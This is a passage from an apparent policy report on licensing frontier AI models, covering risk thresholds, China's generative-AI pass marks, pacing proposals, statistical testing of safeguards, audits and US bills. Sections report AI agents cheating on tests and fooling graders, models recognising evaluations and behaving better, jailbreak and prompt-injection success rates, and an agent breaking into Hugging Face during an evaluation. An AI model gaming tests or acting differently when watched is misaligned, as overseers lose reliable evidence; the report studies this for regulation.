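The researchers could not set a usable threshold for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. AI so far helps most with planning and least with the physical work. If a group would already get through planning 80% of the time, perfect advice at that stage would raise its overall chance of success by only a quarter. A model's high score on a biology exam is therefore weak evidence about the risk of an attack.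 Trials in which people use a model to plan laboratory work are better evidence, but only Anthropic runs them and nobody else can replicate them. There have also been almost no modern attacks to check the estimates against.

The physical stages may not remain a barrier, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are making them easier. A licensing authority would have to either base its biological requirement on expert judgement and say so openly, or wait for data from real incidents.

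### Results, designs and management processes

A regulator can write the requirement as a result to achieve, such as stopping nine in ten skilled attackers, and let the developer choose how. This form allows the most ways to comply, and a firm that finds a cheaper safeguard keeps the savings. But it works only where a test can measure the result, so it currently suits safeguards against cyberattacks better than those against biological weapons.

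A design requirement specifies which safeguard developers must use. A law could require, for instance, that developers keep sensitive models on tightly restricted computing clusters, as Anthropic has begun to do. Inspectors can check this easily, and a small firm knows exactly what to buy. But every firm must use the same method even after someone invents a better one. A developer could also comply fully and still have an unsafe model, because the requirement covers only the dangers its drafters knew about.

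Process requirements, such as the safety frameworks in the state laws, govern how a company reaches its decisions. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain, which suits a technology whose dangers keep changing. However, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

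A licence could combine all three kinds of requirement. A design requirement suits the security of model weights, because thefts are rare and improving security after one is too late. A requirement to achieve a measured result suits resistance to misuse. For dangers that nobody can yet test for, a process requirement may be the best available, though it gives the public a weaker guarantee.

### Absolute limits and added risk

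The 0.2% limit in the earlier example is absolute, so it applies whatever other firms have released. Some developers also consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's policy takes other developers' behaviour into account in this way. This makes sense because, if anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, refusing a licence to an equally capable one protects nobody and leaves customers with less choice.

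If regulators judge each model by how much it adds to the risk already on the market, total risk can keep growing. Suppose each new model may add up to 10%. After ten releases, the total could grow to 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰) without any developer breaking the rule. Regulators would also attribute the whole increase from a new ability to the first firm to release it, while its imitators would appear to add almost nothing. One reckless release, perhaps from a country without licensing, would relax the requirement for everyone.

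A fixed baseline avoids this upward creep. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by rivals do not weaken it. A regulator could cap total risk and use marginal risk only to decide which models to examine first. But if unlicensed models alone reached the cap, no model could qualify for a licence. Ministers would then have to admit that the country faced more risk than they had promised, and decide whether to keep the cap.

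### China's numerical pass mark

China already uses numerical pass marks for generative AI. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Under it, providers are to assess themselves and submit the results when they register a service with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced it in November 2025 and has the same main tests.

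| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

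The last line prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. Few Western proposals include such a limit. Without one, a strict refusal requirement could make models useless for ordinary medical or security work.

The 90% mark is an average over 31 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Providers write their own bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum of 50 on each of the more serious risks and 20 on each of the others. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would appear about 25 times in a random sample of 1,000. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% if it got the rest right. A licence for frontier models would need a separate pass mark for each severe danger, so that a model that helps with a weapon could not pass by doing well on other questions.

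Two providers can also reach 90% on questions of different difficulty, a problem that company thresholds share. A 95% refusal rate may be adequate for insults, but it would be far too low for weapons advice if users could rephrase a question 20 times. TC260-003 directs providers to watch for malware and for biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no numerical threshold for them. The standard shows that a government can apply a numerical test to a large industry, though it does so mainly for objectionable content, where a single failure rarely matters much.

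### Applying a written line

Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit roughly two years of past progress into one. The company may conclude that it has met the threshold because it has observed such a speed-up or because it expects one. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of its current ones.

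A few days earlier METR, with access to internal data and staff, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. This estimate left room for judgement, and a company could have read the same evidence and decided to wait. Well-specified tasks are only part of AI research, and any conclusion also depends on which earlier years count as normal and how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from extra staff and chips.

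Anterola and colleagues offer a common version of this threshold, under which a model must make AI progress at least five times faster than its trend for at least three months. They treat it as equivalent to Anthropic's in the extra progress it represents, which is correct, since five times the normal pace for three months and twice the normal pace for a year both give 12 months of extra progress. The common version is easier to audit, but it would let a developer continue at double speed indefinitely, even though a year at that speed would meet Anthropic's threshold.

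Anthropic applied its wording to its own disadvantage, based on a forecast. A licensing authority could not count on every developer to do that when a finding might stop a profitable model. It would need either a threshold based on observed results, which may come late, or an outside body with the power to make the forecast.

### Tying capability gains to safety milestones

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed using such thresholds to control how fast companies advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one possible scheme, in which a developer whose model reached a defined capability threshold could not advance it further or put it into use without evidence of specific safety properties.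 The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Authorities would be able to block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its capabilities. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a separate rule would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Because the wait ends on a date, it is easier to enforce than a milestone that ends when the developer produces the evidence, but it guarantees only time to examine the model.

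Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of such rules to itself. It put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while it improved alignment and the protection of its weights. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making the next one more capable. WPXI reports that Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. When developers are this close, a legal rule would be easier on a cautious firm than a voluntary delay, because its rivals would have to stop at the same milestone.

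Critics think the proposal is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, called the waits "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, agreed with much of the essay but noted that Anthropic's lobbyists had backed only one federal bill, which would have narrowed the government's power to block models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellect, which in effect sets the acceptable risk from such systems at zero and makes the remaining steps unnecessary.

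Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue more fundamentally that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval could amount to "safety-washing". A milestone partly answers this objection if the burden of proof lies with the developer, because a developer that lacks evidence then cannot continue training. It does not help if officials accept evidence that later turns out to be worthless. That seems most likely at the biological threshold, for which no adequate test yet exists. Legislators who adopted the scheme would have to choose between stopping development there and accepting expert opinion as proof.

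### Changing a requirement without surprising developers

Any fixed test will go out of date. The best models already score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Models also get further through the simulated network attack when they can use more tokens. As computing becomes cheaper, a limit of 100 million tokens will cover a shrinking share of what an attacker can afford, so a model may pass even though it has become more dangerous in practice.

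Companies currently revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's earlier policy named sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible danger but deferred setting a threshold for them, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic may have had sound reasons, but when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

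A licensing law could set a different timetable for revising each part of the safety requirement. Ministers might fix the acceptable yearly risk for five years, since public values change slowly. The regulator could update capability thresholds and safeguards every year, and replace individual tests whenever they stopped being useful. If the law also published the formula for dividing the acceptable risk among licence-holders, a developer could calculate in advance how its requirement would change when a tenth developer was licensed.

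When the regulator changes its tests, it needs a way to keep the standard constant. It could run the old and new versions on the same models and set the new pass mark so that the same ones pass. If it meant to raise the standard, it would have to say so, give notice, and allow time for models already in training. For urgent dangers, it could impose a stricter requirement immediately, with an expiry date and published reasons. The Society for Computers & Law says that under the British committee's plan, a material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would also trigger a new assessment. Developers could plan for this more easily if the regulator listed examples of material changes.

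Regulators should also be able to loosen requirements. Anterola and colleagues left out the benefits of AI for defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. If defence cancelled three quarters of the added harm from common, low-skill attacks, their $68 billion estimate would fall to about $31 billion. That is still far too high to justify unrestricted access by their benchmark. But a regulator that never counted such gains would keep some safeguards long after they stopped being worthwhile.

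## Testing whether a model meets the requirement

A requirement is of little use unless an evaluator can check whether a particular model meets it. Evaluators are government bodies or outside organisations that test models or audit developers. A full evaluation for a licence would have six stages. The evaluator would check which version of the model it has received, measure the model's dangerous abilities, attack its safeguards, inspect the developer's practices, examine the written argument that the model is safe, and report its findings. Evaluators already do much of this work, but they usually do the stages separately and with the developer's consent.

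### The version and access supplied

The same trained model can behave differently with new standing instructions, a looser filter or an extra tool, so the evaluator has to record all of these. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also take a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with that of the model the public is using. Without that check, a developer could pass the test with a more restricted version than the one it sells.

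Evaluators also need a version of the model that is never released to the public, with its safeguards off, to learn what the model could do for someone who got round those safeguards. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Deeper access would let an evaluator study the model's internal activity or retrain it. Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to work where the developer cannot watch, because a company that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them.

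### Tests of dangerous capability

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never took full control of its target, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, scored 76.2% and took control in 20 of the 41 cases.

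The evaluators also ran the simulated 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. That one success proves that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to show how often, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the model had failed all ten times, the rate could still have been as high as 26%. Showing that a model lacks an ability therefore takes far more testing than showing that it has one. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so success there may overstate the danger to a well-run company.

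A low score can also mean that the evaluator did a poor job. IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to get the model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was flawed.

Independent tests can contradict a developer's own. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly level with the leading US models, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's wider finding that Chinese models were losing ground, because a private index showed a fairly steady gap. The article also suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. A licensing authority could settle such disputes more easily if a second evaluator repeated the tests that decided a case.

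### Tests of safeguards

The evaluator next turns the safeguards back on and tries to defeat them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block either kind of cyber work, so evaluators did not need statistics to judge them. But when a model refuses every time, the evaluator has to decide how many refusals are enough to conclude that the model meets the requirement.

Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

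(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If the rule allowed one failure, the evaluator would need about 4,700 trials.

Testing the earlier example requirement, that safeguards must stop nine in ten skilled attackers, takes only 29 attackers if none of them succeeds. But each attacker might need several days, whereas software can run 3,000 simple prompts overnight.

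Whatever the pass mark, an unsafe model will sometimes pass or a safe one will sometimes fail. The table shows a model's chance of passing under three possible rules when the law allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Model's true failure rate | 3,000 trials, no failures allowed | 3,000 trials, up to 3 failures | 7,750 trials, up to 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (twice the limit) | 0.2% | 15% | Less than 0.1% |
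| 1 in 1,000 (at the limit) | 5% | 65% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 (half the limit) | 22% | 93% | 46% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a tenth of the limit) | 74% | More than 99% | 99% |

The first rule rejects most models that are twice as safe as the law requires. Allowing three failures in the same number of trials lets those models pass, but it also passes 15% of models that are twice as dangerous as the law allows. Only more trials reduce both errors. If the danger is a mass-casualty weapon, the strict rule makes sense, and developers will have to aim well below the limit to be reasonably sure of a licence. For a lesser harm, denying customers a useful product may be a worse error than licensing a model that exceeds the limit.

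The regulator must also count repeat applications. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the strict test, so a developer that submitted it 14 times would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

All these figures assume independent trials. If an evaluator writes 30 attacks and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 prompts may carry little more information than 30 trials. The upper bound would then be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

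### Why attackers are not a random sample

Attackers look for a prompt that works, then reuse it and share it. A model that fails on only 1 in 1,000 randomly chosen prompts could still fail every time on a particular prompt.

A public competition in 2025 showed that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Gray Swan (2025), the AI security start-up that organised it, reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and that about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. But on a selected set of the attacks, a single attempt worked in 20% to 60% of cases and ten attempts nearly always worked, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on others too.

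Some newer models resist attacks much better. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, including one in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weakened under sustained pressure.

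A licence test should therefore specify how many skilled attackers it uses and how long they have, instead of how many prompts. The evaluator should report the most successful attack as well as the average, because criminals will copy the most successful one.

### Cheating and test recognition

Models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for instance by finding the answer key. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat in this way across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At a rate of 0.8%, an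 agent with 100 chances to cheat would have a 55% probability of doing so at least once.

Twenty-five scenarios are enough to separate a rate of 0.8% from one of 62.8%, but too few to rank the best models reliably. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra always cheated, and weighted all 26 equally, the model's rate would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. CheatBench, another benchmark, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, the lowest of the models it covered, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Under a law that simply required "less than 5% cheating", Opus 5.5 would pass or fail depending on which benchmark the regulator chose.

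Models also cheat on tests of their abilities. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with written rules, then used another AI model to check the records for violations. All five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures because the monitor may have missed cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models, when asked afterwards, called their cheating wrong less than half the time. CAISI has also found leaked solutions and attempts to fool the grader in its own tests.

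If a model cheats on a hacking exercise and nobody notices, it will look more capable than it is, and a regulator might wrongly refuse it a licence. AISI's staff read the records by hand to catch cheating, which takes time that a licensing authority might not have.

A model can also pass a test it should fail because it recognises that it is being tested. According to system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, is a recent example. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, a pass is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

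The earlier formula can show how much less. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials provide any information, so the upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − q))

If a model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean trials as tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. Nobody knows precisely what share of trials a model recognises, so the evaluator cannot give a firm bound. A pass is still some evidence, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Recognition also matters less for safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter that blocks certain requests. For the model's own behaviour, the regulator would need to compare the test results with monitoring data after release.

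### The developer's practices

Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole company, partly to avoid "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves the best-known product and misses a riskier system. The missed system could be a special version for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions than anything the company sells.

An inspector would interview staff from several departments and compare release checklists and records of decisions with the written policy. Repeating a sample of the company's own tests can show whether it published only the favourable ones, and computing records can reveal undisclosed training runs. The inspector must also check how well the company protects the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards that the evaluator tested. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

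### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for other dangerous systems. The developer would write the case and the evaluator would look for weaknesses in it.

Suppose a developer claims that its model meets the requirement to stop nine in ten skilled attackers. Its case might rest on four supporting claims:

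| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the evaluator might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely succeed | None of 29 attackers got through | Recruit more skilled attackers or give them longer |
| Customers will get the version tested | Matching signatures | Sample the public service without warning |
| The safeguards will stay on | Rules on who can change them | Interview the engineers who have permission |
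| Nobody can steal the weights | Security records | Hire specialists to attempt a break-in |

The overall claim fails if any one of these fails, so a developer with excellent evidence for only three of them should not get a licence. A safety case is also more flexible than a single test because a developer with an unusual safeguard can explain why it works, but a skilled writer can make a weak case look strong. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify the evidence directly, and draw unfavourable conclusions if a company withheld information without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

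### The report and its level of assurance

The evaluator should report what it examined, how confident it is in its findings, and what would make them out of date. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. The public might see a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes the regulator would receive the full one. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An annual review of a company's management may be enough, but a new release should trigger a fresh assessment, and software can monitor the public service continuously.

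To make reports comparable, they propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What an audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, plus test logs, decision records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
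| 3: high | Several years | All models, with authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records from the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately, and that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

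Level 1 would be a weak basis for a licence. Auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them, and a company has much more reason to mislead them when the result decides whether it may sell its product. Level 2 costs more, but $1 million is only 0.2% of the annual revenue at which California's heaviest duties start.

### Who should evaluate

Government staff, private auditors, or evaluators embedded in the companies could do this work.

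| | Government evaluators | Private auditors | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, in the US by agreement | Whatever the contract allows | Potentially all models, records and meetings |
| Skill | Strong on weapons and intelligence; hard to match industry pay | Can hire specialists and compare companies | Detailed knowledge of one company |
| Security clearance | Easiest to arrange | Often lacking | Depends on the employer |
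| Independence | Free of the company but exposed to politics | At risk if the company pays | At risk from close working relationships |
| Capacity | Small in the US | Can grow with demand | One team for each company |

Government has a clear advantage in testing for the worst dangers because it has security clearances, and a realistic test of weapons advice may itself contain secrets. CAISI's agreements permit classified testing with specialists from other agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside organisations have neither the clearances nor the capacity to replace government. He has introduced a bill for mandatory reviews that would give the National Security Agency access to each covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release.

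CAISI has little capacity either. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story. At IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads, that would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP put CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million by including part of a temporary loan. It estimates that a basic centre would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls for at least $100 million, whether CAISI or private auditors vet the models.

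CAISI can stretch its budget by working with private firms. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The administration has renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

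The centre's independence is also in doubt. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked its staff to report there informally. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said the centre's leaders were being moved closer because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The change might bring the centre more influence and money. But if the centre also decided licences, a developer that failed could reasonably ask whether the tests or politicians had decided the result, and outsiders could not check without published findings.

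Private auditors are further from politics, but AI companies can now limit their access or stop using them. A law could fix that by giving accredited auditors a right of entry. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditing under public supervision, with a separate body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They would also restrict staff moves between audit firms and AI companies, and at level 3 would not let the company pay its own auditor. Sexton doubts that private auditors would easily get classified information. He also notes that the current bills to license them don't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

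Embedded evaluators, which an Australian parliamentary committee has recommended, could watch a training run as it happened and see models that the company never released. They would also hear about staff worries that never reached a formal report. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting company secrets with measures such as monitored laptops and work on company premises under confidentiality agreements. A greater risk than leaked secrets is that evaluators come to see the company's problems as its managers do. Regular rotation between companies would reduce that risk and let evaluators compare companies, though with each move they would lose some of their knowledge of the last company's systems.

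Embedding evaluators at developers would also require many more people. Six evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $10.5 million a year at IFP's rate, slightly more than CAISI's annual allocation. A regulator with limited money could start with the developers closest to the frontier and use private auditors for the rest, while keeping the classified weapons tests for its own staff.

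## Granting, refusing and withdrawing a licence

After an evaluator reports on a model, an official still has to read the report, decide whether the developer may go ahead and take responsibility for the decision, usually against a deadline. No American law yet creates such a procedure for AI models, but bills in Congress contain most of its parts. In June 2026, the government forced two models offline without any of those parts.

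### From application to decision

A developer would apply by identifying the exact version of the model, describing how it plans to release it, and submitting evidence that the model meets the safety requirement. The agency would first check that the application is complete, and the review period would normally start only once it is.

Suppose the law allows 30 days to review a complete application, with one 30-day extension, and a developer applies on 1 March. On 10 March the agency notices that one test used an older version of the model, and the developer sends a new result on 15 March. The review period starts that day, so with the extension the agency has until 14 May, 74 days after the developer applied. An agency that wanted more time could keep finding gaps, so the law should let it send only one list of missing items before the review period starts.

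The agency can then approve the model, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Conditions are useful when a model is safe for some customers but not for everyone. The agency might permit tiered access, in which vetted security firms get a model's hacking abilities and the public gets a version that refuses such work. Officials should have to tie each condition to the safety requirement, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would accept many demands unrelated to safety.

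A refusal is most useful to the developer if the agency explains which change would lead to approval. A panel of technical experts is best placed to hear an appeal that the agency misread the evidence, but a developer that thinks the agency exceeded its powers needs a court. The Constitution limits what any American licensing agency may do.

When the evidence is thin, the result often depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer asking for a licence would normally have to show that its model is safe, so an inconclusive test would lead to refusal. When the government wants to withdraw a model that people already use, lawmakers tend to put the burden on the government, so the model would stay on the market after the same inconclusive test. A developer therefore gains a lot by releasing a model before anyone has examined it closely.

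### Suspending a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains the most detailed American procedure for stopping a model. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this risk using almost the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws.

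The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too close for that, the Secretary could act immediately and explain why in writing. The order would then follow this timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| Day 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
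| Day 10 | Deadline for the developer to request a hearing |
| 30 days after the request | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling |
| 7 days after the ruling, or day 45 if earlier | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 90 days after a final order | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the ruling, so the developer's first appeal goes to the office that shut down its model. Except for constitutional claims, courts can't hear a challenge until there is a final order. A federal court in Washington could then overturn that order if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, judges review whether the decision was reasonable and do not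 substitute their own.

An order can apply only to certain users, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning or distilling the model. The developer can ask for the order to end and must get an answer within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and a wilful violation would be a crime.

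These powers suit emergencies better than ordinary enforcement. In the earlier example, each developer was allowed a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a disaster. A model with a 2% chance would be at ten times the limit, but the Secretary might struggle to show that disaster was imminent. A licensing law would also need an ordinary power to withdraw a licence when the holder breaks its conditions or no longer meets the safety requirement.

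### Permission to train, to use internally and to release

A government can require permission at three points in a model's life, and the regulator knows more at each one.

| Permission | What the regulator can examine | Harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | The plan, the computing site, its security, and results from earlier models | Theft or escape of a model that the company cannot yet control | Nobody can test a model that does not exist |
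| To use internally | A trained model and the company's controls on it | A breakout from the company's systems, or AI research that outpaces safety work | Outsiders rarely see internal use |
| To release | The finished model with its safeguards | Misuse by customers, or publication of weights that nobody can recall | The company may already have run the model for months |

Most proposals focus on release, where a regulator has the best evidence and can easily see whether a company has obeyed. But the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in an internal evaluation, so a licence for release would not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also cover development and internal use. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. It would require companies to get authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models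 and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Officials could license a training run in stages, without having to predict everything the model will do. They could approve the security of the site and the first part of the run, then require a test before the developer continued. The test would catch some dangers early but miss abilities that appear only after later reinforcement learning.

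Amodei's proposed wait of about 60 to 90 days would restrict one kind of internal use, in which a company uses a much more capable model to improve its successor. It would delay the successor by less than the full wait, because researchers could carry on with the older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast, and the successor takes longer than the wait to build, then:

delay to the successor = length of the wait × (1 − 1/s)

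A 90-day wait to use the new model delays its successor by 30 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 45 days if it makes research twice as fast. Evaluators would still get the full 90 days to examine the new model, which is probably the rule's greater benefit. They would also need the company's computing records, since an engineer could easily use the new model to fix a bug in the code that trains the next one.

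### When the regulator misses its deadline

A law that sets a deadline for reviewing models has to specify what happens if the government misses it. The American AI Security Act, a mandatory-review bill that Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced with Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review a model before its release or after a substantial modification. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government failed to finish its review on time, according to MeriTalk.

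Automatically approving a licence when the agency misses its deadline protects the developer from never getting an answer and gives officials a strong reason to finish. But officials are most likely to be late with unfamiliar models that are hard to assess, which are the worst candidates for automatic approval.

A shortage of staff could make such approvals common. Suppose the NSA had three teams and each review took a team 45 days, so that they could finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submitted 30 new or modified models a year, the backlog would grow by about six a year, and any model that waited more than 15 days for a team would miss the 60-day limit. Developers could also improve their chances of such an approval by submitting several models at once.

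Treating silence as a refusal would prevent the release of unexamined models, but officials could then block a product without giving reasons a court could review. A better rule might depend on whether the release can be undone. If the agency missed its deadline, a developer could offer the model to vetted customers through its own servers, where it could still withdraw access. The developer would have to wait for a decision before publishing the weights, but could ask a court to order the agency to make one.

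The FRONTIER Act has the reverse problem, because an official's delay could put a suspended model back on the market while the danger remains. If the developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then cannot issue a final order, which requires both a ruling on the hearing and a provisional order still in force. Another provisional order would require materially different facts. Congress could prevent the lapse by letting a judge extend the provisional order for a short, fixed period.

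### How the US government acted in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the source of the classified cyber benchmark for "covered frontier models". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

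Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The provision keeps officials from treating the framework as a source of licensing power, but it does not stop them from using powers they already have under other laws.

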